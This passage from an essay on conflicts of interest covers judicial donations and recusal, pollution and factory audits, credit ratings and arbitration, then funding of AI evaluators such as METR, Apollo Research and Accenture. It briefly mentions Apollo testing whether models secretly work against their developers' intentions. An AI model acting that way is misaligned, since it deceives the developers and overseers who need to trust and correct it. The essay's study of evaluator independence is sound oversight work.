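The baseline is also weak because it includes only Nevada, Ohio and Wisconsin. Unless the controls capture it, anything else that makes judicial races expensive in those states could look like an effect of their recusal rules. With so few baseline states, the usual standard errors also tend to make results look more certain than they are. A before-and-after comparison would help, but only Georgia changed its rule during the study. In Wisconsin, business groups spent millions on the 2007 and 2008 races before the court adopted its permissive rule at their request in 2010. Donors' influence on recusal rules may therefore explain some of the association.

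Edelstein and Benesh tried to strengthen their case by separating donors who appear in court from those who don't. Lawyers and lobbyists gave 78% less where codes didn't mention contributions and 75% less where codes named them. For ideological groups, which care more about the general direction of the law, the coefficients imply falls of 62% and 72%, which are not much smaller. These estimates are less certain, partly because only 132 races had any such donations, and neither was statistically significant. Edelstein and Benesh conclude that recusal rules do not influence ideological groups at all, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that the rules specifically deter people seeking favours.

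The study also leaves out money that never passes through a candidate's campaign, so it would have counted only $1,000 of Blankenship's $3 million. A strict rule might lead donors to pay for independent advertising instead. The study did not examine whether judges who raised less money decided cases differently.

### Judges ruling on themselves

Recusal often fails because the judge with the conflict of interest decides whether to step aside. As of 2016, justices in 35 states made that decision themselves, according to Brennan Center figures cited in *Unlimited donations, weak recusal rules led to record Wisconsin Supreme Court campaign* (Sandler, 2025). In Wisconsin, the other justices cannot overrule a justice's decision to stay on a case. A litigant who objects can ask the U.S. Supreme Court to hear a due process claim, but that court accepts few cases and has found only one such violation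 involving campaign money.

Alabama's legislature passed a law requiring judges to recuse themselves over large contributions, but nobody has enforced it. Edelstein and Benesh say this often happens to judicial conduct rules made by legislatures rather than courts. However, Banks Miller and Brett Curry found in 2013 that an Alabama recusal statute made large donations from several kinds of donor less likely. Perhaps donors take a law seriously until they learn that judges ignore it, or perhaps something else discouraged them.

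Even when a judge steps aside, public trust recovers only partly. In a 2012 experiment, James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira gave people a story modelled on *Caperton* and varied what the judge did. According to Edelstein and Benesh, recusal moderately improved people's opinion of the court but was "far from the complete restoration" of its impartiality and legitimacy. The effect is probably smaller outside an experiment, because most people never hear that a judge has stepped aside. They are more likely to hear about a judge who refuses.

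### Wisconsin's recusal dispute

Wisconsin has argued about recusal for nearly two decades. In 2007, Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce (WMC), the state's largest business group, spent about $2.2 million supporting Annette Ziegler's campaign for the state supreme court, while her own committee raised about $1.45 million. Soon after taking her seat, Ziegler heard a large business tax case in which WMC had filed a brief, and she wrote the 4–3 opinion for the side WMC favoured. A month later she stepped aside from a case brought by two trade associations that had each given her campaign $8,625. Unlike WMC, the associations were parties to their case, which matters legally, but each had given only about 1/250 of what WMC spent.

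Without Ziegler, the court split 3–3 in the associations' case. Wisconsin's supreme court has no substitutes for justices who step aside, so a recusal can leave it unable to decide a case (AI evaluation may have a similar problem, because few organisations can take over a test). The court's conservative majority relied partly on this risk in 2010, when it voted 4–3 that a lawful campaign contribution alone could not require a judge to step aside. It also argued that automatic recusal would imply that any contribution damages a judge's integrity. Justice Patience Roggensack added that disqualifying a judge cancels the votes of everyone who elected her.

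The majority took the wording of the new rules from proposals by WMC and the Wisconsin Realtors Association, one of the two associations in Ziegler's earlier case. Ziegler voted for the rules, as did Michael Gableman, whose 2008 campaign had benefited from $1.8 million of WMC spending. Clinger and Yablon point out that no justice withdrew from the rulemaking, although some had received support from the groups proposing the rules.

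In 2017, 54 retired judges asked the court for a stricter recusal rule. Supreme court justices would have had to step aside if they had received, or benefited from, more than $10,000 from a party or lawyer. Other judges would have had lower limits. The petitioners also proposed letting appeals judges fill in for absent justices, which would have prevented tied votes. They noted that the legal maximum for an individual's contribution had risen from $1,000 to $20,000 since 2010. The court rejected the petition by five votes to two. Justice Rebecca Bradley said it attacked judges' "integrity and their character", according to WPR's *Conservative Wisconsin Justices Reject Recusal Standards*.

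The two sides' views on recusal changed when control of the court changed. In 2023 the Democratic Party gave nearly $10 million to Janet Protasiewicz, whose victory created a liberal majority, and Republicans demanded that she leave a case about the state's electoral districts. Bradley now wrote that "justice is now for sale in Wisconsin". Bradley had herself taken part in earlier litigation over those districts, although one of the parties was a leader of a group that had spent $2.6 million supporting her. Protasiewicz stayed on the case and voted with the 4–3 majority for new maps.

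Spending on the 2025 race reached $114.2 million, a national record for a judicial election. Sandler notes that this excludes $30.3 million that Elon Musk spent on an effort to hand out cheques to conservative voters. The winner, Susan Crawford, had received about $11.7 million from the Democratic Party. In November, she refused a request from Republican congressmen to step aside from a dispute over congressional districts, writing, "I alone decide the outcome" (Crawford 2025, *Wis. Business Leaders for Democracy v. Wis. Elections Comm'n*). She cited the 2010 rule that conservative justices had adopted from a draft by their own supporters.

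Crawford gave three main reasons her case was unlike *Caperton*. The plaintiffs had filed the lawsuit months after the election, the Democratic Party was not a party to it, and the Democratic Party's contributions were a small part of total spending and roughly matched what the Republican Party gave her opponent. These reasons fit the Supreme Court's test closely, and she was probably right about the law. But the last reason is about whether the money decided the election, and a judge may feel just as grateful for $11.7 million when her opponent has received nearly as much.

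In January 2026, Richard Niess, a retired judge, petitioned the court to change its rules again. His group's proposal set no dollar limit but would have judges consider stepping aside whenever a contribution raised a reasonable question about their impartiality. Justice Brian Hagedorn, a conservative, said the proposal felt like "PR cover" (Lehr 2026, *Wisconsin Supreme Court weighs judicial recusal rules*). A trial lawyers' association objected that judges often cannot trace who paid for a political committee's donation. On 4 June the court voted 5–2, with Hagedorn in the majority, to have a committee study the question.

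That vote did not change the rules, and as of that month the Wisconsin Supreme Court's online record of the petition (2026) listed no date for a next step. The committee may not have long before the issue returns. In September, Wisconsin Lawyer's *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026) predicted challenges to the congressional districts in the court's 2026–27 term, and both political parties have spent heavily on the justices who would hear them.

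### Public money in North Carolina

A state can also reduce judges' need for donors by helping to fund their campaigns. In 2002 North Carolina passed a law offering public money to candidates for its highest courts, beginning with the 2004 elections. To qualify, a supreme court candidate had to raise between about $35,000 and $66,000 from at least 350 registered voters, in gifts of no more than $500. If she also accepted limits on her spending, the state gave her about $200,000 for a contested general election, and more if an opponent who had refused public money outspent her.

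Hazelton and colleagues compared how justices voted before and after the law passed, using the only six who served in both periods. Two of them, Sarah Parker and Robert Edmunds, joined the scheme and four did not. The justices cast 492 votes in 125 cases on which the court had divided. This table gives the share of votes for the plaintiff (or the prosecution, in criminal cases), depending on which side's lawyer had donated to the justice.

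| Which side's lawyer had donated | Joined, 1997–2002 | Joined, 2003–2009 | Did not join, 1997–2002 | Did not join, 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's | 0% | 17% | 100% | 40% |
| Neither side's | 48% | 51% | 56% | 59% |
| Plaintiff's | 80% | 20% | 43% | 33% |

Before the reform, the two justices who later took public financing voted heavily for the side whose lawyer had given them money, but afterwards this pattern disappeared. Hazelton and colleagues estimate that public financing reduced these justices' likelihood of voting for their donors by about 60 percentage points (a regression coefficient of −0.605), compared with the justices who stayed out.

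The headline figure of 60 points also combines changes in both groups of justices. The published coefficients imply that, among the two who joined, a lawyer's donation was associated with about 42 points more support before the reform and about 3 points more afterwards, a fall of 39. Among the other four, who never took public money, a donation was associated with 25 points less support before the reform and 4 points less afterwards, a rise of 21. About a third of the 60 points therefore comes from these four.

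It is hard to see why those four justices would have voted against their own donors before 2003, and the simplest explanation is chance. Before the reform, the two justices who joined had heard only eight cases involving a lawyer who had donated to them, and they heard nine afterwards. If both groups' early records were partly due to chance, we would expect both to move toward zero later, as they did. Using a statistical method designed for small numbers of justices, Hazelton and colleagues found a 7% probability of a result this large arising by chance, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

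Parker and Edmunds also chose to join. The study's method accounts for lasting differences between them and their colleagues, such as party or general attitudes to donors, but not for the possibility that a justice joined because they were already becoming warier of donors. Even if the whole effect is real, it applies to justices willing to give up private money. A justice who depended heavily on rich supporters would have had more reason to refuse.

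Three of the four justices who stayed out of public financing never ran again, one because he reached the compulsory retirement age. Research on lame ducks suggests that these three may also have had less reason to please donors, which would make public financing look less effective than it was. Excluding them hardly changes the result, but it leaves only one justice for comparison. The study's evidence is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

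In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that gave candidates extra public money when opponents outspent them, and a federal judge then struck down a similar provision in North Carolina's scheme. According to State of Elections (2012), these extra funds had been crucial to Parker's re-election in 2006. Without them, a candidate who accepted public money might be unable to respond to a rich opponent. North Carolina's governor signed a repeal of the scheme in August 2013, although most candidates had taken part, the Center for American Progress reported.

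Public financing cannot replace the money that outside groups spend independently. In Wisconsin's 2011 supreme court race, both candidates accepted state grants and kept to their spending limits. Their campaigns accounted for less than a quarter of the $5.9 million spent on the race, and the legislature repealed the scheme soon afterwards. New Mexico is now the only state that pays for judicial campaigns. In 2022 its fund provided $1.1 million of the $1.2 million spent, so public money can dominate a race when outside groups stay away, but the fund has not yet done so in a race with heavy outside spending like Wisconsin's.

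### Retention elections and single terms

Judges have no opponent in retention elections and rarely lose them. A judge who expects to win without much of a campaign has less need of donors. But an interest group can still pay for a campaign to remove her, so a judge with a controversial case may worry about money.

Nobody has isolated the effect of retention elections on favouritism. Edelstein and Benesh left these elections out of their study, partly because fundraising data were scarce. They note that many of the states that use them, including Arizona, California and Missouri, also have strict recusal rules. If judges in those states favour donors less, the cause could be the elections, the rules or a general dislike of money in court.

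Limiting judges to a single long term would go further, because no judge could run for re-election. The votes of lame-duck justices, who could not run again, were less closely linked to campaign money. But that evidence concerns older justices at the end of their careers, and none of it comes from a court whose justices all serve a single term.

A single term also leaves the first campaign in place and could make it more valuable to donors, since helping to choose a justice for 12 years is worth more than helping to choose one for six. Edelstein and Benesh controlled for term length, and their estimates fit this idea. Each additional year in a justice's term was associated with about 22% more money raised, though this could easily be due to chance. The increase in money from lawyers and lobbyists was about 37%, which was statistically significant. The states compared differ in many other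 ways, but the estimates suggest that longer terms could give donors more reason to influence who becomes a justice, while weakening justices' motive to favour donors.

States could avoid this by appointing judges for as long as they behave properly, as the federal government does. Hunter (2015), in *Do Nonpartisan, Publicly Financed Judicial Elections Enhance Relative Judicial Independence?*, argues that only such tenure secures independence, and that North Carolina's reforms achieved their goals only marginally. Whoever appoints judges with this tenure still chooses people who share their views. But these judges don't need to campaign again or find another job, whereas a judge who leaves at 55 after a single term may want work from the companies whose cases she decided.

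## Do auditors and arbitrators find differently when the judged firm pays or picks them?

In most settings that researchers have measured, auditors and arbitrators go easier on a firm that pays them or helps to choose them. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. A reform that stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, and added checks on the auditors' work, cut these false reports by about 80%. Payment alone may matter less. In inspections of working conditions, auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did.

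Accuracy is much easier to study in pollution audits than in business lawsuits, where nobody can look up the correct decision, because a second team can measure the same chimney and compare the results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence over an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all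 the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
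2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

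To score an auditor, the researchers calculated this difference for each pollutant:

d = (auditor's reading − re-measured reading) / standard deviation of re-measured readings

They averaged d separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the colleges' exactly would score 0, and one who reported every pollutant one standard deviation too low would score −1.

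Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The published regression coefficients imply the following rates for all pollutants together.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, when re-measured | 55.7% | 61.5% |
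| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, but the colleges found 59%.

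Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the whole result cannot be explained by plants under the old system hiring auditors who were lenient with everyone. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system than at one that had hired it. When Duflo and colleagues also subtracted the re-measured pollution, the difference within firms was in the same direction but less certain, with a 12% probability of a difference this large arising by chance.

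About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the other plants (standard error 0.10). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. But in the paper, the fall is mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution is small and statistically insignificant. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

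The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. These plants also risked the most severe action from the regulator if auditors reported honestly. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of the regulator's actions when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% when it exceeded ten times the limit.

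### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system received all four. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to separate the effects. Testing all 16 possible combinations would have left about 30 plants in each.

They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, an auditor who wants work next year has a reason to be lenient. If the regulator chooses the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the plant can offer a bribe, or the auditor can skip the visit and keep the fee. If somebody checks a few readings but plants still hire the auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings auditors work.

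Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start, but pay for accuracy began only in the second year, so it cannot explain the whole effect. When it began, the pollution they reported jumped by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests that the pay helped. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because something else could have changed at the same time. Re-measurement may also have had its own effect, since audit firms under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their other clients.

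Higher fees alone probably did little to make auditors less lenient. Firms that worked under both systems could spend the extra money on all their audits, yet they remained lenient with the plants that hired them. A regulator that copied only the central pool would be trying something the Gujarat experiment never tested.

Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the experiment, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. The changes included random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and checks by academic auditors. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither plants nor officials have any discretion. Plants still pay for their audits but cannot negotiate the fee.

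India's national audit rules of 2025 also call for random selection and bar auditors from projects where they have financial or family ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that firms do not pay their auditors directly. Even the evidence from Gujarat covers only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with auditors.

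### When only the payer changes

Big clothing and electronics brands often require audits of their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and similar violations. The brand pays for some audits and the factory pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) used this difference in who pays to study 16,795 audits that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

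When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations, or roughly 6 per audit instead of 6.5. The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so the difference can't be explained by the paying factories always having been better run. It also adjusted for whether the visit was a surprise, how many audits the factory had already had, and the audit team's training and experience.

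The payer was only a control variable in this study, which was mainly about the auditors' social ties and backgrounds, and nobody assigned it at random. For example, a factory might have started paying for its own audits at about the time it improved its safety. However, the brands nearly always decided who paid, and in interviews Short and colleagues found no sign that a factory's record influenced the choice. More importantly, nobody checked for violations the auditors had missed, so the 8% is a difference between the two kinds of audit and doesn't show how accurate either kind was.

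One likely reason this effect is so much smaller than the one in Gujarat is that most of these factories paid for the audit without gaining control over it. The brands usually decided which factories to audit, and a brand that found an auditing company too soft could hire another. Because all the data came from one auditing company, the study would also miss any leniency that arises when factories choose among auditing companies. Its figure is therefore weak evidence about a market in which the audited firm both pays and picks the auditor.

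Compliance Week's *The auditor's role in supply chain due diligence* describes how auditors responded after a newspaper investigation found that private auditors had repeatedly missed child labour. Auditors reported pressure to deliver light-touch findings, both from the firms that hired them and from the companies or suppliers that arranged and paid for the audits. They also said there were reasons unrelated to this pressure, such as children using false identification and some working at night after the auditors had left.

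### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings by subscription, but the large agencies now charge the company that issues the bond. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Between those years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and both agencies often rated the same bond.

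*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the change, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

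S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality. An agency has most to gain by pleasing the issuer in the first case, and the issuer most needs a favour in the second. Duflo and colleagues cite two newer studies that fit this explanation. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team.

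A higher rating can be more accurate, though. Suppose a manufacturer has won a large order but not yet announced it. An agency that works for investors sees only the published accounts and gives the company a mediocre rating. An agency under contract with the manufacturer learns about the order and gives a higher, more accurate rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds evidence for this explanation in the same historical period. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers also predicted higher future profits. If the optimism had been a favour to clients, it should have been unrelated to future profits, or even followed by disappointing ones.

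Both findings may be right, since working for issuers could give an agency better information about most companies and also tempt it to inflate its ratings of a few lucrative ones. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found among weaker bonds could reflect either effect, because shaky companies may also have the most to explain in private. The 1974 ratings were for ordinary corporate bonds, which agencies had been rating for decades. They may be a poor guide to newer and more complicated products, where investors are less likely to notice an inflated rating.

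In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate structured products, the bundles of mortgages and other loans whose inflated ratings had contributed to the financial crisis. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings but could no longer have chosen the agency. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead required the SEC in section 939F to study the idea and to set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never created the system.

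### Competing for customers

Many American drivers must have their car's exhaust tested, and can choose which private garage does it. Drivers want to pass, so a garage that wants them to come back has a reason to pass them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

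Economists usually expect competition to improve a service, and in a sense it did here, since drivers got what they wanted. A strict test would have benefited the people breathing the exhaust, but they were not the customers. Rules that limit price competition can make the problem worse, because a garage that cannot offer a cheaper test has more reason to attract drivers by being lenient.

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied how garages responded when a state tightened its car emissions limits. They found that more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They also found that the number of results dropped sharply at the legal threshold, much like the cluster of pollution readings just below the limit in Gujarat.

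These results matter for proposals to expand the market for AI auditors. More auditors would make it easier to replace a bad one, and would reduce the field's reliance on a handful of experts. But if developers choose their own auditors, each new auditor also gives them another place to look for a favourable opinion.

### Arbitrators who need to be chosen

Customers of American stockbrokers generally cannot sue over bad advice, because their contracts send disputes to arbitration. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, runs the process and sends both sides a random list of arbitrators, usually ten for each seat on the panel. Each side strikes up to four names and ranks the rest, and FINRA appoints the remaining arbitrator with the best combined ranking. Arbitrators earn roughly $1,200 to $2,900 for a typical case and nothing for being on FINRA's roster.

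Letting each side strike names works well if both know the arbitrators. If ten arbitrators are ranked from friendliest to brokers to friendliest to customers, the broker strikes the last four, the customer strikes the first four, and one of the two in the middle gets the case. But a customer who knows nothing about the arbitrators strikes four names more or less at random. The broker still removes the four friendliest to customers, so the case always goes to one of the six friendliest to brokers.

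Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was, allowing for the type of complaint, the financial product, the adviser's record, and the place and time. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

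Some of the apparent differences between arbitrators are statistical noise. Adding arbitrators' identities to the analysis raised the share of variation in awards it explained from 19% to 55%. But when Egan and colleagues randomly shuffled the arbitrators among cases, the share still reached 37%, so about half of the increase came from fitting thousands of names to limited data. They shrank their estimates to correct for this, including the 14-point figure.

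For 536 cases, the data also include the full random list from which the two sides chose. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average ones. Because everyone on a list was a candidate for the same case, differences between cases can't explain this.

Other results suggest that the brokers' advantage comes from knowledge. Customers whose lawyers specialised in these disputes got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators assigned to customers who represented themselves. Before 2007, each side could strike as many names as it liked. When FINRA limited each side to four strikes, the brokers' advantage fell by more than half.

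Striking names can favour brokers through selection alone, even if no arbitrator changes a decision. But arbitrators who want more work also have a reason to become friendlier to the side that knows their record. If every arbitrator does this, comparing them with one another will not reveal it, because the whole pool has shifted towards that side.

Egan and colleagues therefore built a model in which arbitrators weigh their own idea of a fair award against the money they earn by being chosen. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by about $60,000. Roughly 60% of this gain ($36,000) would come from ending the brokers' advantage in striking names from the list, and 40% ($24,000) from arbitrators no longer leaning towards the industry. Even a well-informed customer cannot avoid that bias, since the list may have no neutral arbitrators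 left.

The split depends on the model, because nobody can observe what arbitrators would have awarded if they did not need to be chosen. The evidence from the random lists is much firmer. But the model helps explain why paying a judge more can have opposite effects in different systems. In Gujarat, higher fees were part of a successful reform in which plants could not choose their auditors. In the arbitration model, doubling the fees lowers the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators try harder to win the more valuable appointments.

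### Leniency without intent

Many auditors who favour a client probably do not realise they are doing it, though the Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have. In an experiment by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, published in 2010, volunteers valued a company from the same information while acting for different sides in its sale. Their valuations favoured the side they were acting for. Their private estimates did too, even though the experimenters rewarded accuracy in those, so the volunteers seem to have believed their own figures.

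Changing who pays may only change the direction of the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client was an investor instead of the issuer, and participants' credit ratings still moved towards the client's position. An insurer that pays for an audit of an AI company could also prefer a particular result.

Auditors' findings can also start to favor a firm without any new payment. Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had inspected the factory before. The returning auditor might have grown friendly with the managers, or might have rechecked the problems from the last visit and missed new ones. Teams with more training recorded more violations, which suggests that some apparent leniency is a failure to notice violations.

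Rewards for accuracy worked in Gujarat, where someone could re-measure the pollution. They are harder to use when an auditor must decide whether a company's safeguards are "adequate", because there is no measurement to check and an honest auditor can more easily favour the company without realising it.

A common response to conflicts of interest is to disclose them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether this helps in a 2005 study, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was higher exaggerated the value, and they exaggerated more when participants knew about the arrangement. Participants who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than those of participants who had not been told.

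Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or may raise their figures because they expect the recipient to discount them. The recipient then has to guess how large the distortion is. An insurer who reads dozens of audits and later sees which companies suffer losses could learn to correct for it, but the participants in the experiment had little to learn from.

### Can reputation keep paid auditors honest?

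Defenders of auditee-pays arrangements, in which the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, reply that an auditor's main asset is its reputation, because an opinion is worth buying only if other people believe it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, summarises the argument that a rating agency depends too heavily on investors' confidence to risk it for any single fee. It also cites studies, including one by Jiang and colleagues, that found higher ratings from agencies paid by issuers.

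The best evidence for the defence is that bond ratings became better predictors of default after issuers began to pay. Bond investors lose money when a rating is wrong, follow the same agencies for years, and eventually see which companies default. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that participants in the experiment on ratings for investors leaned less towards their client when the rated company's own investors were more sophisticated. Arbitration between unions and employers offers similar support. Both sides know the arbitrators well and can reject anyone who favours the other side, and Egan and colleagues cite older research that found little difference between arbitrators.

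Reputation works differently when the people who choose the auditor are not the ones harmed by a bad audit. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, garages gain customers by being known for passing cars. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but false reports still became routine there. They suggest that a market with a few large audit firms gives better incentives because each firm has more to lose, but add that recent American history shows even this is not always enough without oversight.

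Legal liability could keep auditors accurate where reputation does not, by making them pay for the harm their mistakes cause, but the threat has to be credible. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their licences and having their reports for other plants declared void, but almost nobody checked their readings. An investor who loses money after a bad financial audit has a reason to hire lawyers and look for the error, while a family living downwind of a dye factory can seldom afford to.

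## Who pays the organisations that evaluate AI models?

Philanthropists pay for METR and most of the work of Epoch AI, two of the best-known evaluators. Apollo Research and Irregular charge the companies whose models they test, and British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators need a developer's permission to examine its model before release, whoever pays them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began letting some evaluators work inside their companies. Both companies can redact what these evaluators publish.

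### METR and its donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to its website, METR has never taken money from an AI company. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

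METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR could still lose some of this promised money, but a reserve of this size makes it easier to publish something a donor dislikes.

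METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts a lot of free use of their models, which it spends on research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew this free use, much of METR's work would become more expensive. METR has $71 million in commitments, so it could probably pay for the use it needs of models already on sale. It could not buy access to an unreleased model, so a developer could still put pressure on METR by withholding that access.

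METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. In one report it disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises METR's candour but argues that the same ties would disqualify a financial auditor, who could not audit people she had lived with or dated.

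That standard would be hard to meet because the field is small and many testers know people at the developers. METR could still keep the staff with the closest ties off particular assessments, which would protect its findings better than disclosure alone.

### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, thinks evaluators should be paid for their work, as they are in older industries. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Its policy bars fees that depend on the result, and grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must not work on that developer's evaluation.

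These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts but, as with the brokerage arbitrators, leave the problem of repeat business.

In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving the charity that sponsored it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Such a company can raise money from investors, who may want it to grow, and the developers it evaluates are among its most obvious customers.

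Irregular, which tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, has venture capital investors, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A testing firm that earned all its revenue equally from three such clients would get 33% from each, more than twice the 15% cap that some professions use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, among its outside testers. It said it reports testers' findings in its own model documentation "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

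Gray Swan, a security startup, sells testing and protection for AI systems. It also runs public competitions to break models' safeguards, and AI developers are among the sponsors. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee. Any test that Gray Swan runs on an OpenAI model could therefore look like a conflict of interest, even if Kolter takes no part in it.

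The largest of these arrangements is with Accenture, the consulting company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that it was paying directly because neither exists yet.

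A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial part of this test. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal annual instalments, each would be about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty, the much smaller Accenture business leading the work, could depend far more on Anthropic's money.

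Accenture has another reason to want good results. According to Stanciuc, it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A damaging report on Claude could embarrass Accenture with those clients. A cap on fees would not address this conflict, because the money at risk comes from clients other than Anthropic.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

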